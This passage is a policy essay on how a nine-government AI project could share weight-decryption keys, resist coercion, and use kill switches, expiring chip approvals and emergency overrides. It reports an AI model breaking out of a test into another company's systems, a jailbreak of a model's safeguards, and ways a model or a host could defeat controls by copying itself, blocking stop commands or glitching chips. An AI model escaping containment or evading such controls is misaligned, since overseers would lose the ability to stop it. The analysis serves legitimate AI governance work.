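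It isn't obvious which of these threats should count as coercion. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawful force or the threat of it, and a signature has no effect if somebody threatened the official who gave it. The governments that drafted the convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. By that standard, a founder that approves a deployment to avoid tariffs has not been coerced.

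An occupying power can take over the institution that gives the orders. In March 1939, days after German troops entered Prague, the Czechoslovak central bank told the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer 23 tonnes of its gold, stored in London, to Germany's central bank. The Germans had forced the directors to sign, but the order was formally correct and the BIS carried it out. A second order, for almost 27 tonnes that the Bank of England held directly, failed because Britain had blocked Czechoslovak assets.

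A criminal or a foreign agent might threaten the officials who hold a share. This is harder if the founder has split the share among several agencies.

A court or ministry can also give the custodian a lawful order. The US government gave an AI company such an order in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

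Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Its main instruction, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

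The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the problem grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them.

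Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis was plausible but the facts were unclear. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Model weights are the clearest example of such technology, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. Customers send their questions to the company's servers, so a control on the weights alone would have affected foreign employees but left foreign customers connected.

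To cut off the customers, the department had to treat remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said the opposite about cloud software in three advisory opinions. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

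On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models had been offline for 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to powerful new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

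One customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore never settled whether the order was lawful.

### What a host state can do without a key

The US government needed only its authority over the company that ran the models to stop them. It did not hold a key or send anyone to a data centre.

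The nine-founder project would be exposed to the same kind of order, because MacAskill wants it to hire one or more companies to develop the AI and names three American ones as examples. A similar letter to an American contractor could cut off the other eight founders' ministries and scientists while the contractor's American staff kept working. The other founders could gather six shares without the US and open a copy of the weights abroad, but they would also need engineers who could run the model without the contractor.

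The order also gave the US bargaining power. Anthropic made its promises while it was trying to get its models back. Some of those promises extended work it was already doing with the government, so it is hard to say how much the shutdown added.

A treaty could give the project more protection than a private company has. American officials, for instance, may not enter the UN headquarters in New York without the Secretary-General's consent. The founders could negotiate similar immunity for the project's buildings and staff, but it would also have to cover the contractor, or the host could send its letter to the contractor instead. A host willing to break the treaty could still ignore the immunity.

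The host would also suffer. Rozenshtein thought that both sides wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the EU had been offered Mythos in early June and lost it within days. Losing a model this way gives partners another reason to insist on their own copies of the weights.

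### Duress signals, delays and notice

A duress signal is a second PIN or phrase that appears to work but secretly raises an alarm. If an official enters it with a gun to her head, the machine shows her approval as accepted but doesn't count it.

Giving a false approval under coercion works best with a delay. If every approval takes effect a week later, the attacker can't tell a real one from a false one until then. Plain shares of a decryption key take effect immediately. If the official hands over a false share, the attacker will find out as soon as the weights fail to open, when the official may still be in the room.

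An ally could also fake duress to escape a commitment. Suppose Canada approves a deployment, voters object, and the government then says that someone forced it to agree. If founders may withdraw an approval during the delay without giving a reason, a false claim then gains Canada little except an excuse. Once the deployment has begun, the same claim would let Canada break its commitment. The founders could therefore accept every claim of duress without proof until the delay ends, and none afterwards. This would be unfair to a government that really was under duress throughout the delay.

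A delay also forces an attacker to keep control of every coerced founder until the delay ends, which may be difficult for kidnappers but won't be for an occupying army. It doesn't help against coerced refusals, because the weights stay locked during the delay, which is what that attacker wants.

Telling all the founders about each approval gives them time to act during the delay. In 1939, an enforced waiting period and notice to other governments might have saved the first 23 tonnes of gold. Public notice can also bring in outsiders. The US government did not publish its June order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, but Anthropic announced it the same day. By Sunday, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed a letter supporting the company.

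A host could forbid its contractor to say anything, so the notice should go out automatically from machines in several countries. Some deployments will be secret, and in those cases only the founders can receive the notice. Publicity can also make a government less willing to back down.

### Holders abroad and suspended shares

Japan could station one of its share holders in its embassy in Canberra. If an invader captured Tokyo, that official could still approve an action, so this is the only one of these defences that also helps against coerced refusals. But she would normally take orders from Tokyo, and her family might still live there. She would need instructions on when to stop obeying those orders, and she would have to judge whether a minister on the telephone was speaking freely. Australia could also put pressure on her.

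The other founders could instead suspend a share if they believe its holder has been coerced. Machines that check signatures can ignore the suspended share. For a decryption key, the other founders have to issue themselves new shares and delete the old ones, and at least six of them must take part.

Suspending a state, like losing a founder, is dangerous if the threshold falls with the number of active shares. If Germany and the Netherlands, two supply-chain states, were suspended, a two-thirds threshold would require five of the remaining seven shares, and the Five Eyes could meet it on their own. Anyone who wanted that result would only need to persuade enough founders that the two states were under Russian pressure.

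Keeping the threshold at six prevents this but makes it easier to block a deployment. If three founders oppose a deployment and manage to suspend one of the six supporters, only five approvals are left.

A reasonable rule would let a founder suspend its own share immediately, while the others would need six votes to suspend it. Six founders can already decrypt the weights, so if the threshold stays fixed, the power to suspend would give them no new access. The suspension should end after, say, 30 days unless six founders renew it. A coerced government might have to wait for those six votes before its share stopped counting, so the delay on approvals has to be longer than the vote takes.

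### When the host takes the data centre

MacAskill proposes kill switches and divided weights in case the US seizes the data centres. How well encryption works depends on whether the model is running when they are seized.

If the computers are off when the soldiers arrive, the US gets only encrypted files and one share of the key, and it needs shares from five more founders to decrypt them. If the model is running, the chips already hold the weights in readable form, and only the hardware's protections prevent the US from copying them. As the host, the US can take as long as it likes to get past those protections. US companies may also have designed the chips, and the government can order them to help.

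Dividing the running model between two data centres helps if the second one is abroad, because a host government that seizes the centre on its territory then gets only part of the weights. A split between Virginia and Texas would not protect against the US, which could seize both sites. The partners would have to accept slower operation, since the two parts must exchange data across an ocean, and notice a seizure quickly enough to switch off their part.

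A kill switch has to work before the host copies the weights or cuts the cable that carries the stop command. (The wider debate about such switches is about more than seizure. In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed one for the US government, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported.)

Once the host has a readable copy, the keys no longer matter, and retraining the model can be cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. It also describes an earlier experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough. That experiment used much older models, and the latest ones would probably cost more to retrain, but hardly enough to deter a government.

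Gomes argues for chips that record training runs and limit unauthorised ones. This could slow a host down if every available chip had the mechanism and the host couldn't disable it. But a state that has just seized a data centre probably owns plenty of other chips.

The partners would still have their half of the project's computers, and the supply-chain states could stop selling equipment to the US. These threats might deter a seizure but can't reverse one.

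### Venezuela's gold

Even without coercion, two groups may both claim to be a state's government. Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England has been caught in such a dispute for years. Caracas puts the amount at 31 tonnes, which *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) values at about $4 billion.

In 2018 the Bank first declined a request to withdraw some of the gold, citing rules against money laundering. In 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó declared himself interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, and Britain recognised him. Each man appointed a board to run Venezuela's central bank, and the boards gave conflicting instructions about the gold, as DW reported.

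JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold* (2022) describes a May 2020 request to the Bank, after which the dispute went to court. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges had to accept the British government's statement about who was president. In July 2022 the High Court refused to recognise the Venezuelan judgments that Maduro's board relied on, so Guaidó's board won. In December 2022 the opposition's own assembly voted to end Guaidó's interim government, and the gold remained at the Bank.

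American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. By April the US had recognised her government, according to Phenomenal World's *Producing Scarcity* (2026). Britain had been more cautious in January, when its foreign secretary told MPs that the Bank of England took "independent decisions" and that the aim of a transition to democracy guided Britain's approach to recognition, as City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* reported.

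On 12 August Rodríguez's government and opposition figures agreed to seek the gold together to help pay for recovery from two earthquakes, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela seeks gold return from BoE for earthquake recovery*. An opposition deputy said the gold would pass through US Treasury accounts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). But on 28 October Rodríguez was still demanding its return. "Enough with the excuses," she said, in Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). She told her foreign ministry and attorney general to begin the necessary procedures, De La Cruz (2026) reported on the state broadcaster's website in *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*.

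Both sides accepted that the gold belonged to Venezuela but disagreed about who could represent Venezuela, and the answer depended largely on the government of the country where the gold was held. Even an agreement between the rivals did not release it quickly. Gold lasts, and its value in London has roughly doubled since 2022, but an AI model would be obsolete long before a dispute like this ended.

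### Who would decide for a joint laboratory?

The Bank of England could keep the gold in its vault while the case was in court. A key share, by contrast, is stored in a device, so whoever seizes the ministry that holds it can use it immediately. The machines will accept that approval even if other governments don't recognize the new president.

The host state's courts would be a poor choice to settle the matter, because they may follow their own government, as the British courts did. In the nine-founder design, the American government could then influence who used the German share. Leaving each founder to decide for itself wouldn't work either, because even close allies can disagree. The US and Britain, both among the nine, took different positions on Rodríguez in January.

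The UN committee that examines delegates' credentials often avoids deciding hard cases. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar and the Taliban's victory in Afghanistan the same year, it postponed a decision, and diplomats appointed before the takeovers kept their countries' seats. Such delay is less tolerable when a seat carries one of nine key shares than when it carries one of 193 votes.

The other eight founders could decide between the two governments by the same six votes that suspend a share, perhaps after hearing a panel of judges whom all nine had chosen in advance. Until they decided, the share would count as unavailable and the threshold would stay at six, so any three of the eight could block decryption, instead of the usual four. A founder might therefore recognise an obscure opposition leader to get a rival's share suspended. Requiring six votes before a dispute has any effect would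 guard against this.

Even stable democracies like the nine founders can have disputes over who is in charge. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and parliament voted to end it a few hours later. Until he gave way before dawn, the president and parliament were giving the same soldiers and officials conflicting orders. Parliament impeached him on 14 December and the acting president on the 27th, so three men exercised the president's powers within a month. The constitution settled who came next, and a joint project could have followed it. But during the first night, the official with South Korea's share would have had to decide whose orders to obey, and a delay of even one day would have spared the other founders from relying on her decision.

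## Should a missing key stop the system?

A missing key can keep the weights locked, but it can't stop a model that is already running, because the chips then hold a readable copy of the weights. If all nine founders withdrew their key shares the morning after the model started, it would keep running.

The refusal starts to matter when the machines restart. A power cut wipes the readable weights from the chips' memory, and loading them again takes six shares. If four founders were refusing, the operators would have a strong reason not to restart any machine, even to install a security update. Similarly, if machines check for six signatures before a training run begins, missing signing keys can block the next run but not the current one.

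To stop a running model, the founders need either a kill switch or approvals that expire. With expiring approvals, the chips stop working when their latest signed permission runs out.

If a host government cuts the cable to a data centre, a stop command can't reach the model, so it keeps running. An expiring approval would eventually stop the model, but it would also do so if a flood cut the cable and nobody wanted a halt.

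### Chips whose permission runs out

The fullest published design for expiring approvals is in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The hardware in the title is an AI chip with a second processor, which checks the chip's work against agreed rules and can stop it. A sealed casing protects both. The basic scheme has four steps:

1. A few major states or blocs act as approvers. The manufacturer builds their public keys into every chip, so that the chip can recognise their signatures.
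2. Every approver must sign each new version of the rules.
3. Each version has a limited lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the chip measures.
4. Users install the next version before the old one expires. If they don't, the chip locks.

The expiry date is meant to move everyone onto the latest rules. Early versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly. But all the chips lock if the approvers can't agree on the next version, much as EU sanctions lapse when one government won't renew them. An approver could use this to demand concessions. A state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips would be especially dangerous, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

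Three months is also far too long to wait in an emergency. If a founder discovers a danger the day after a renewal, the model can run for nearly three more months before the chips lock. Much shorter approval periods would solve this but leave less time to deal with a broken device or a slow parliament. A project that relies on expiring approvals therefore still needs a kill switch.

### Who may extend the old rules?

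The appendix suggests letting some of the approvers extend the current version when they can't all agree on a new one. At the 5% failure rates used earlier, too few founders would be available in 37% of years if all nine had to sign, but in only 0.0033% of years if any five could extend the current version. If any one founder could extend it, the chips would almost never lock.

But making extensions easy also lets a state escape new restrictions. Suppose all nine founders agree on stricter rules after a model does something alarming, and one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there can't detect that newer rules exist. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of cheating this way in a given year, at least one would do so in 37% of years under a one-signature rule, while requiring five signatures would almost eliminate the problem.

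A majority rule works less well with fewer approvers. If there are three blocs and two must sign an extension, any two can threaten to let the chips lock unless the third meets their demands. According to the report on the chips, some people might welcome this, since it could help states insist on more safety or a fairer division of the benefits.

Chips could also give inspectors proof of which version they are running, and block any return to an older one. A state might still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit while it used them in a secret data centre. Each approver could also keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the device can't sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

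The appendix also considers a k-of-n rule like the one in the nine-founder design, but predicts that major states would insist on a veto. Without a veto, a large enough group of states could write rules against one of them, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that is used mostly by that state. The US would face this risk in the six-of-nine design.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A chip whose rules expire could drop to a restricted fallback mode that allows some work but not the most dangerous. In the appendix, this fallback is a permanent set of basic rules, comparable to a bill of rights, that always allows any sufficiently small computation. If the fallback also allowed most uses other than research and development, an expired approval would do much less damage and the founders might not need extensions.

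This would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips. Major states would also probably refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even if their existing services kept running.

The founders could instead accept the veto for research but exempt deployment. Chips for developing new models would lock unless every approver continued to consent, which is defensible if the risks of developing advanced AI fall on all of them. Chips that run hospital or banking services would not need that consent, but would follow basic rules that prevent their use for research.

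Running a model and training it overlap, however. Modern training involves running a model many times and rewarding its better attempts, so a chip that is allowed to run a model can also do part of the training. The rules would have to cover what happens to the model's output as well as what the chip computes.

Under a different rule, restrictions could only loosen over time. Users could keep the version they had, and a missing signature wouldn't stop the system. But the approvers couldn't tighten restrictions in response to a new danger, or force anyone to install a security fix.

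None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that enforcement built into chips is among the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. A quicker route, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), is to change the low-level software on existing chips so that they periodically request authorisation. The chip's manufacturer would have to help, and someone with physical access, such as a host government, might defeat the check by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage while it verifies a signature.

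### When is a halt worth it?

Whether a missing key should stop the system depends on the probability m that the missing key means real trouble, the harm H that a halt would prevent if it does, and the loss C that a halt would cause if it doesn't.

If the system continues, the expected harm is m × H. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − m) × C. Stopping is better when

mH > (1 − m)C, which is the same as m > C/(C + H).

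Suppose a needless pause in training would do 1 unit of harm and continuing through real trouble would do 50. Halting is then the better choice if the chance of real trouble is above 1/51, or about 2%. For a service that hospitals depend on, a needless halt might do 20 units of harm and continuing through real trouble only 5. The chance of real trouble would then have to be above 20/25, or 80%, to justify a halt.

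Nobody knows m for a joint AI project, but a simple example shows how to think about it. Suppose that in any year Germany's approval has a 5% chance of going missing for an innocent reason, such as a broken device, and a 1% chance of going missing because something is badly wrong. Then

m = 1/(1 + 5) ≈ 17%.

That is enough to stop training but not the hospital service.

A telephone call can change whether training should stay paused. Suppose German officials can give a convincing innocent explanation in 90% of the innocent cases, but an attacker could arrange an equally convincing one in only 5% of the bad ones. After a convincing explanation, m falls to about 1.1%, which is below the threshold for pausing training. The founders could pause at once and resume that afternoon.

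The number of missing approvals also matters, though less than one might expect. In the earlier model, four shares went missing by accident in 0.064% of years, and a quarrel among the supply-chain states removed four in another 1%. If half of those quarrels were about a real danger and the rest about money, m would be about 47%, still too low to justify shutting down the hospital service. Several governments may withhold approval together to bargain as well as to raise an alarm.

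The rule can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because a founder has more reason to withhold an approval if its absence stops something valuable. Adding a 4% yearly chance that Germany withholds approval to get a better deal would cut m from 17% to 10%. This wouldn't matter for training, where the bar is 2%, but it could matter for anything with a bar between 10% and 17%.

A longer pause also costs more. A week's pause in training may cost 1 unit, but six months might cost 30, because staff leave and hardware ages. The bar for a six-month pause would then be 30/80, or about 38%. A missing key can therefore justify a short, immediate pause without justifying a six-month one. The founders should use the first few days to find out why the key is missing.

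### Training, services and the things that keep them safe

A single rule for the whole project would be a mistake, because the consequences differ so much between activities. The figures below for training and deployed services come from the examples above, and the others are equally rough guesses.

| Activity | Cost of a needless halt (C) | Harm a halt would prevent (H) | Stop if m exceeds | Sensible default |
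|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | 1 | 50 | 2% | Save the work and pause |
| Releasing the weights | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Keep them locked |
| Deployed services | 20 | 5 | 80% | Continue, or use an older model |
| Security patches | 10 | 10 | 50% | Allow narrow fixes |
| Safety monitoring | 20 | 1 | 95% | Keep running until the model has stopped |

Training is the easiest to pause, because the operators can save the model's current state and carry on later. OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, and that its largest planned run of that kind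 was still on hold in mid-August.

OpenAI also chose to halt by default. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams therefore pause when they are unsure, as they should when the threshold is 2%. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI believes the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

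The company described great cost and delays from pauses that it chose and could end itself. A founder whose training run stopped because Australia hadn't signed would have less control over how long the pause lasted.

It should take even less to block a release of the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. The threshold on the decryption key already provides the right default, since the file stays locked when too few shares are available.

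For deployed services, an older model that the founders already trust may be better than either extreme. Suppose that switching to it causes a loss of 2 units if the alarm is false and leaves 1 unit of harm if the danger is real. With the figures in the table, the older model is then the best choice whenever m is between 33% and 95%, which includes the case of the four missing approvals, where m was 47%. However, the founders would have to keep the older model decrypted and ready, because they might not have six shares when they needed it.

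Delaying a security patch leaves a machine open to attack, but the patch can contain a back door or a mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need approval from different parties. The founders could let three states approve a narrow fix but still require six to approve any patch that changes the approval software.

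Safety monitoring should be the last thing to stop. OpenAI's system checks the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. This uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some of the investigators also need chips to run. A rule by the founders that locked every AI chip at once could switch off the monitors while a copy of the dangerous model kept running somewhere the lock didn't reach.

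### What nuclear weapons can teach

Governments have faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons since the 1950s. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want a weapon always to work when they order its use, and never to work otherwise. A lock that needs a code helps prevent unauthorized use, but it can also block authorized use if the code doesn't arrive.

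In 1960, members of a US congressional committee touring NATO bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on German aircraft and guarded by a lone American soldier, according to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013). In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, the permissive action links mentioned earlier, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Later versions shut down after too many wrong guesses. The locks went first to weapons that an ally's troops might seize, and a joint project's chips face the same danger when they are in a host state.

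Some commanders worried more about a code that didn't arrive. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the people operating the system quietly disabled a safeguard they expected to get in their way. Engineers at an AI project might be tempted to do the same with a lock that kept stopping their work.

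Britain and the US used a strict two-key rule for the 60 Thor missiles stationed in England from the late 1950s until 1963. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by not using its key. Both could accept this because neither depended on Thor. Britain had bombers with its own nuclear weapons, and the US had a much larger force elsewhere. A founder with no other AI system would find a two-key rule harder to accept.

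Navies made the opposite choice for missile submarines. A submarine may be out of contact for long periods, and if it needed a code to fire, an enemy could disarm it by destroying whoever sent the code. American missile submarines therefore had no coded lock until the late 1990s. British crews can still fire without a code from London, as the BBC reported in 2007, although several people on board have to take part. A submarine is also much harder to seize than a bomb on an airfield, so leaving out the lock was less risky.

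Governments have also decided in advance who may act if contact is lost. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Each British prime minister writes the submarine captains a letter to open if the government has been destroyed. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, captains establish this partly by checking whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

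The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Officers in a deep bunker could order a launch if the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, contact with the leaders had been lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions.

Silence alone was not enough in any of these arrangements. The captain makes several checks, and the officers in the bunker needed two other signs. The founders could apply the same rule to their services, shutting them down only when an approval is missing and something else is wrong, such as an alarm from the monitors or a report of troops at a data centre. For training, where the bar for stopping is so low, a missing approval would be enough.

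The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in other respects. A nuclear weapon can deter an attack without being fired, so keeping it locked causes almost no disruption in peacetime, while locking an AI service immediately cuts off its users. No government has had to test its nuclear control arrangements in a nuclear war, either.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed recent argument about stopping AI systems is over an American bill that doesn't involve shared keys. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

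The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, cut off users and shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. Serious incidents include a model hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a lawful shutdown, so the department could act before anyone died. The company would have to preserve the weights, which would make a mistaken halt easier to reverse.

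The system keeps running unless somebody orders a halt. After an order, the company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the system stays off in the meantime, and the request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to court.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and only operators that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill therefore applies mainly to deployed services, where a needless halt does the most harm, and largely leaves out training and testing. A joint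 project should instead concentrate on training and testing, where a needless halt does the least harm.

In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

Supporters of a kill switch argue that nobody should have to improvise a shutdown during an emergency. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complain that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models in June. Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said in the same release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if its developers can stop it.

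This is a good argument for having a brake, but it doesn't show that the brake should come on when a signature is missing. The case for that is that expiring approvals work when the founders are cut off, outvoted or unable to agree that there is an emergency. They also mean that a dangerous project needs continuing support from several governments, whereas with a kill switch somebody has to notice the danger and be brave enough to act.

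Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. The nine-founder design has the same gaps, since MacAskill leaves open whether one founder may use the switches alone. If the founders don't settle these questions beforehand, they will be arguing about them while the model is running.

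### Would rivals keep going?

A halt that applies only to the joint project could let those outside it take the lead. The Act has this weakness too. According to an article on his office's website, Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged that the Act doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The report on hardware guarantees includes a simple model of when a rival would break an agreement. Two blocs are cooperating, which is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the bloc that breaks the agreement first wins with probability p. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Cheating pays only if

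W × (1 − d) × p > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc should cheat only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning.

A one-sided halt could make cheating worthwhile for the rival. Suppose the rival would normally have a 60% chance of winning if it cheated, which gives cheating a value of 0.81. If a missing signature locked the other side's chips for months and raised that chance to 80%, the value would rise to 1.08 and the rival would be better off breaking the agreement. The model probably understates the temptation to cheat, as its designers admit, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe.

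The answer is to bind rivals to the same rule or to keep one-sided halts short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe AI services available. MacAskill's Forethought note proposes giving the joint project a monopoly on developing AGI, either in law or in practice. If either plan succeeded, a pause would cause delay without giving up the lead. Neither plan is in place, and until one is, a needless halt in training does more harm than the 1 unit in the table. If the harm were 10 units, the bar would rise from 2% to 17%, about the same as m in the German example, so a single missing approval would no longer clearly justify a stop.

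### Would the switch do more harm than the model?

Two opinion articles say the Act would endanger the services it is supposed to protect. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure and that regulators should focus on testing, secure design and resilience. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that banks, power grids and water systems will come to depend on AI agents, so a way to force those agents offline is a point of failure that attackers will look for.

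The bill would partly address the worry about services. Officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. This is the restricted fallback described earlier, and it works only if the backup exists and somebody has tested it.

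The comparison with the Clipper Chip is less convincing. The article concedes that the chip exposed people's secrets, while a kill switch threatens only a service's availability. Under the Act, the company would operate the switch, and companies can already turn off their own models, as Anthropic did in June. Officials would gain a new power to issue orders but no new access to the machines.

The objection is much stronger when foreign governments hold the switches themselves. ControlAI, a campaign group, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments should have kill switches and suggests there could even be an international one. More ambitious proposals would gather most advanced AI chips into a few shared facilities and give every participating state a way to disable them. The idea builds on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted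 that rival powers would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. An agreed off-switch would at least be safer than a missile strike on a data centre.

For a small founding state, the power to stop the system by withholding its key may be the main reason to join. CyberScoop's article raises the question of what foreign government would want to depend on American AI that an American company can switch off. Germany might accept such a system if it could switch it off for the Americans too.

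But every holder is another target, and in the nine-founder design, false alarms and stolen credentials across nine governments would cause a needless halt in more than a third of years. The founders could reduce the damage by making halts expire too. For example, one founder could stop a service for three days, and it would stay off longer only if two others agreed. An attacker who had stolen one government's credentials could then cause only a short outage. A pause in training could instead last until six founders approved a restart.

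Expiring approvals also create a target, because an attacker can stop the system by blocking the renewals. Renewing early makes this harder. If each approval lasts 90 days and the founders renew it every 30, an attacker has to block the renewals for at least 60 days. But founders who want to stop the system by refusing to sign must also wait at least 60 days. Ninety days might suit a hospital service, while a training run could need a new approval every week.

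The chips must also avoid locking by mistake. Petrie and Aarne list accurate clocks and rare false alarms among their requirements. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of locking by mistake each day, one will do so about every ten days. That could interrupt a training run that uses all of them.

The model might try to defeat the kill switch. DW reported concerns that models could become sophisticated enough to bypass one, and Axios noted that a powerful system runs on many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". An expiring approval is harder to get past. A model only has to block or ignore a command to defeat a kill switch, but to outlast an expiring approval it has to forge the signatures of six governments, tamper with the chips or copy itself to machines without the lock. Copying itself is probably the easiest of these, and a missing key can't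 stop the model once it reaches a computer that doesn't require one.

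## How would an emergency override work?

A break-glass override lets people bypass the normal approval rule in an emergency, provided the system records what they do and somebody reviews it afterwards. The nine founders might want an override if an urgent security patch needed six approvals and four governments weren't answering. The override would have to let the other five repair the machines without letting them take the model's weights.

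### Act first, explain later

In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) imagines someone who arrives early at work to print a proposal before a deadline and finds that the printer's settings have changed. The administrator can't be found, and ordinary users don't have permission to edit the settings file. The person misses the deadline because of a restriction that is sensible on most days.

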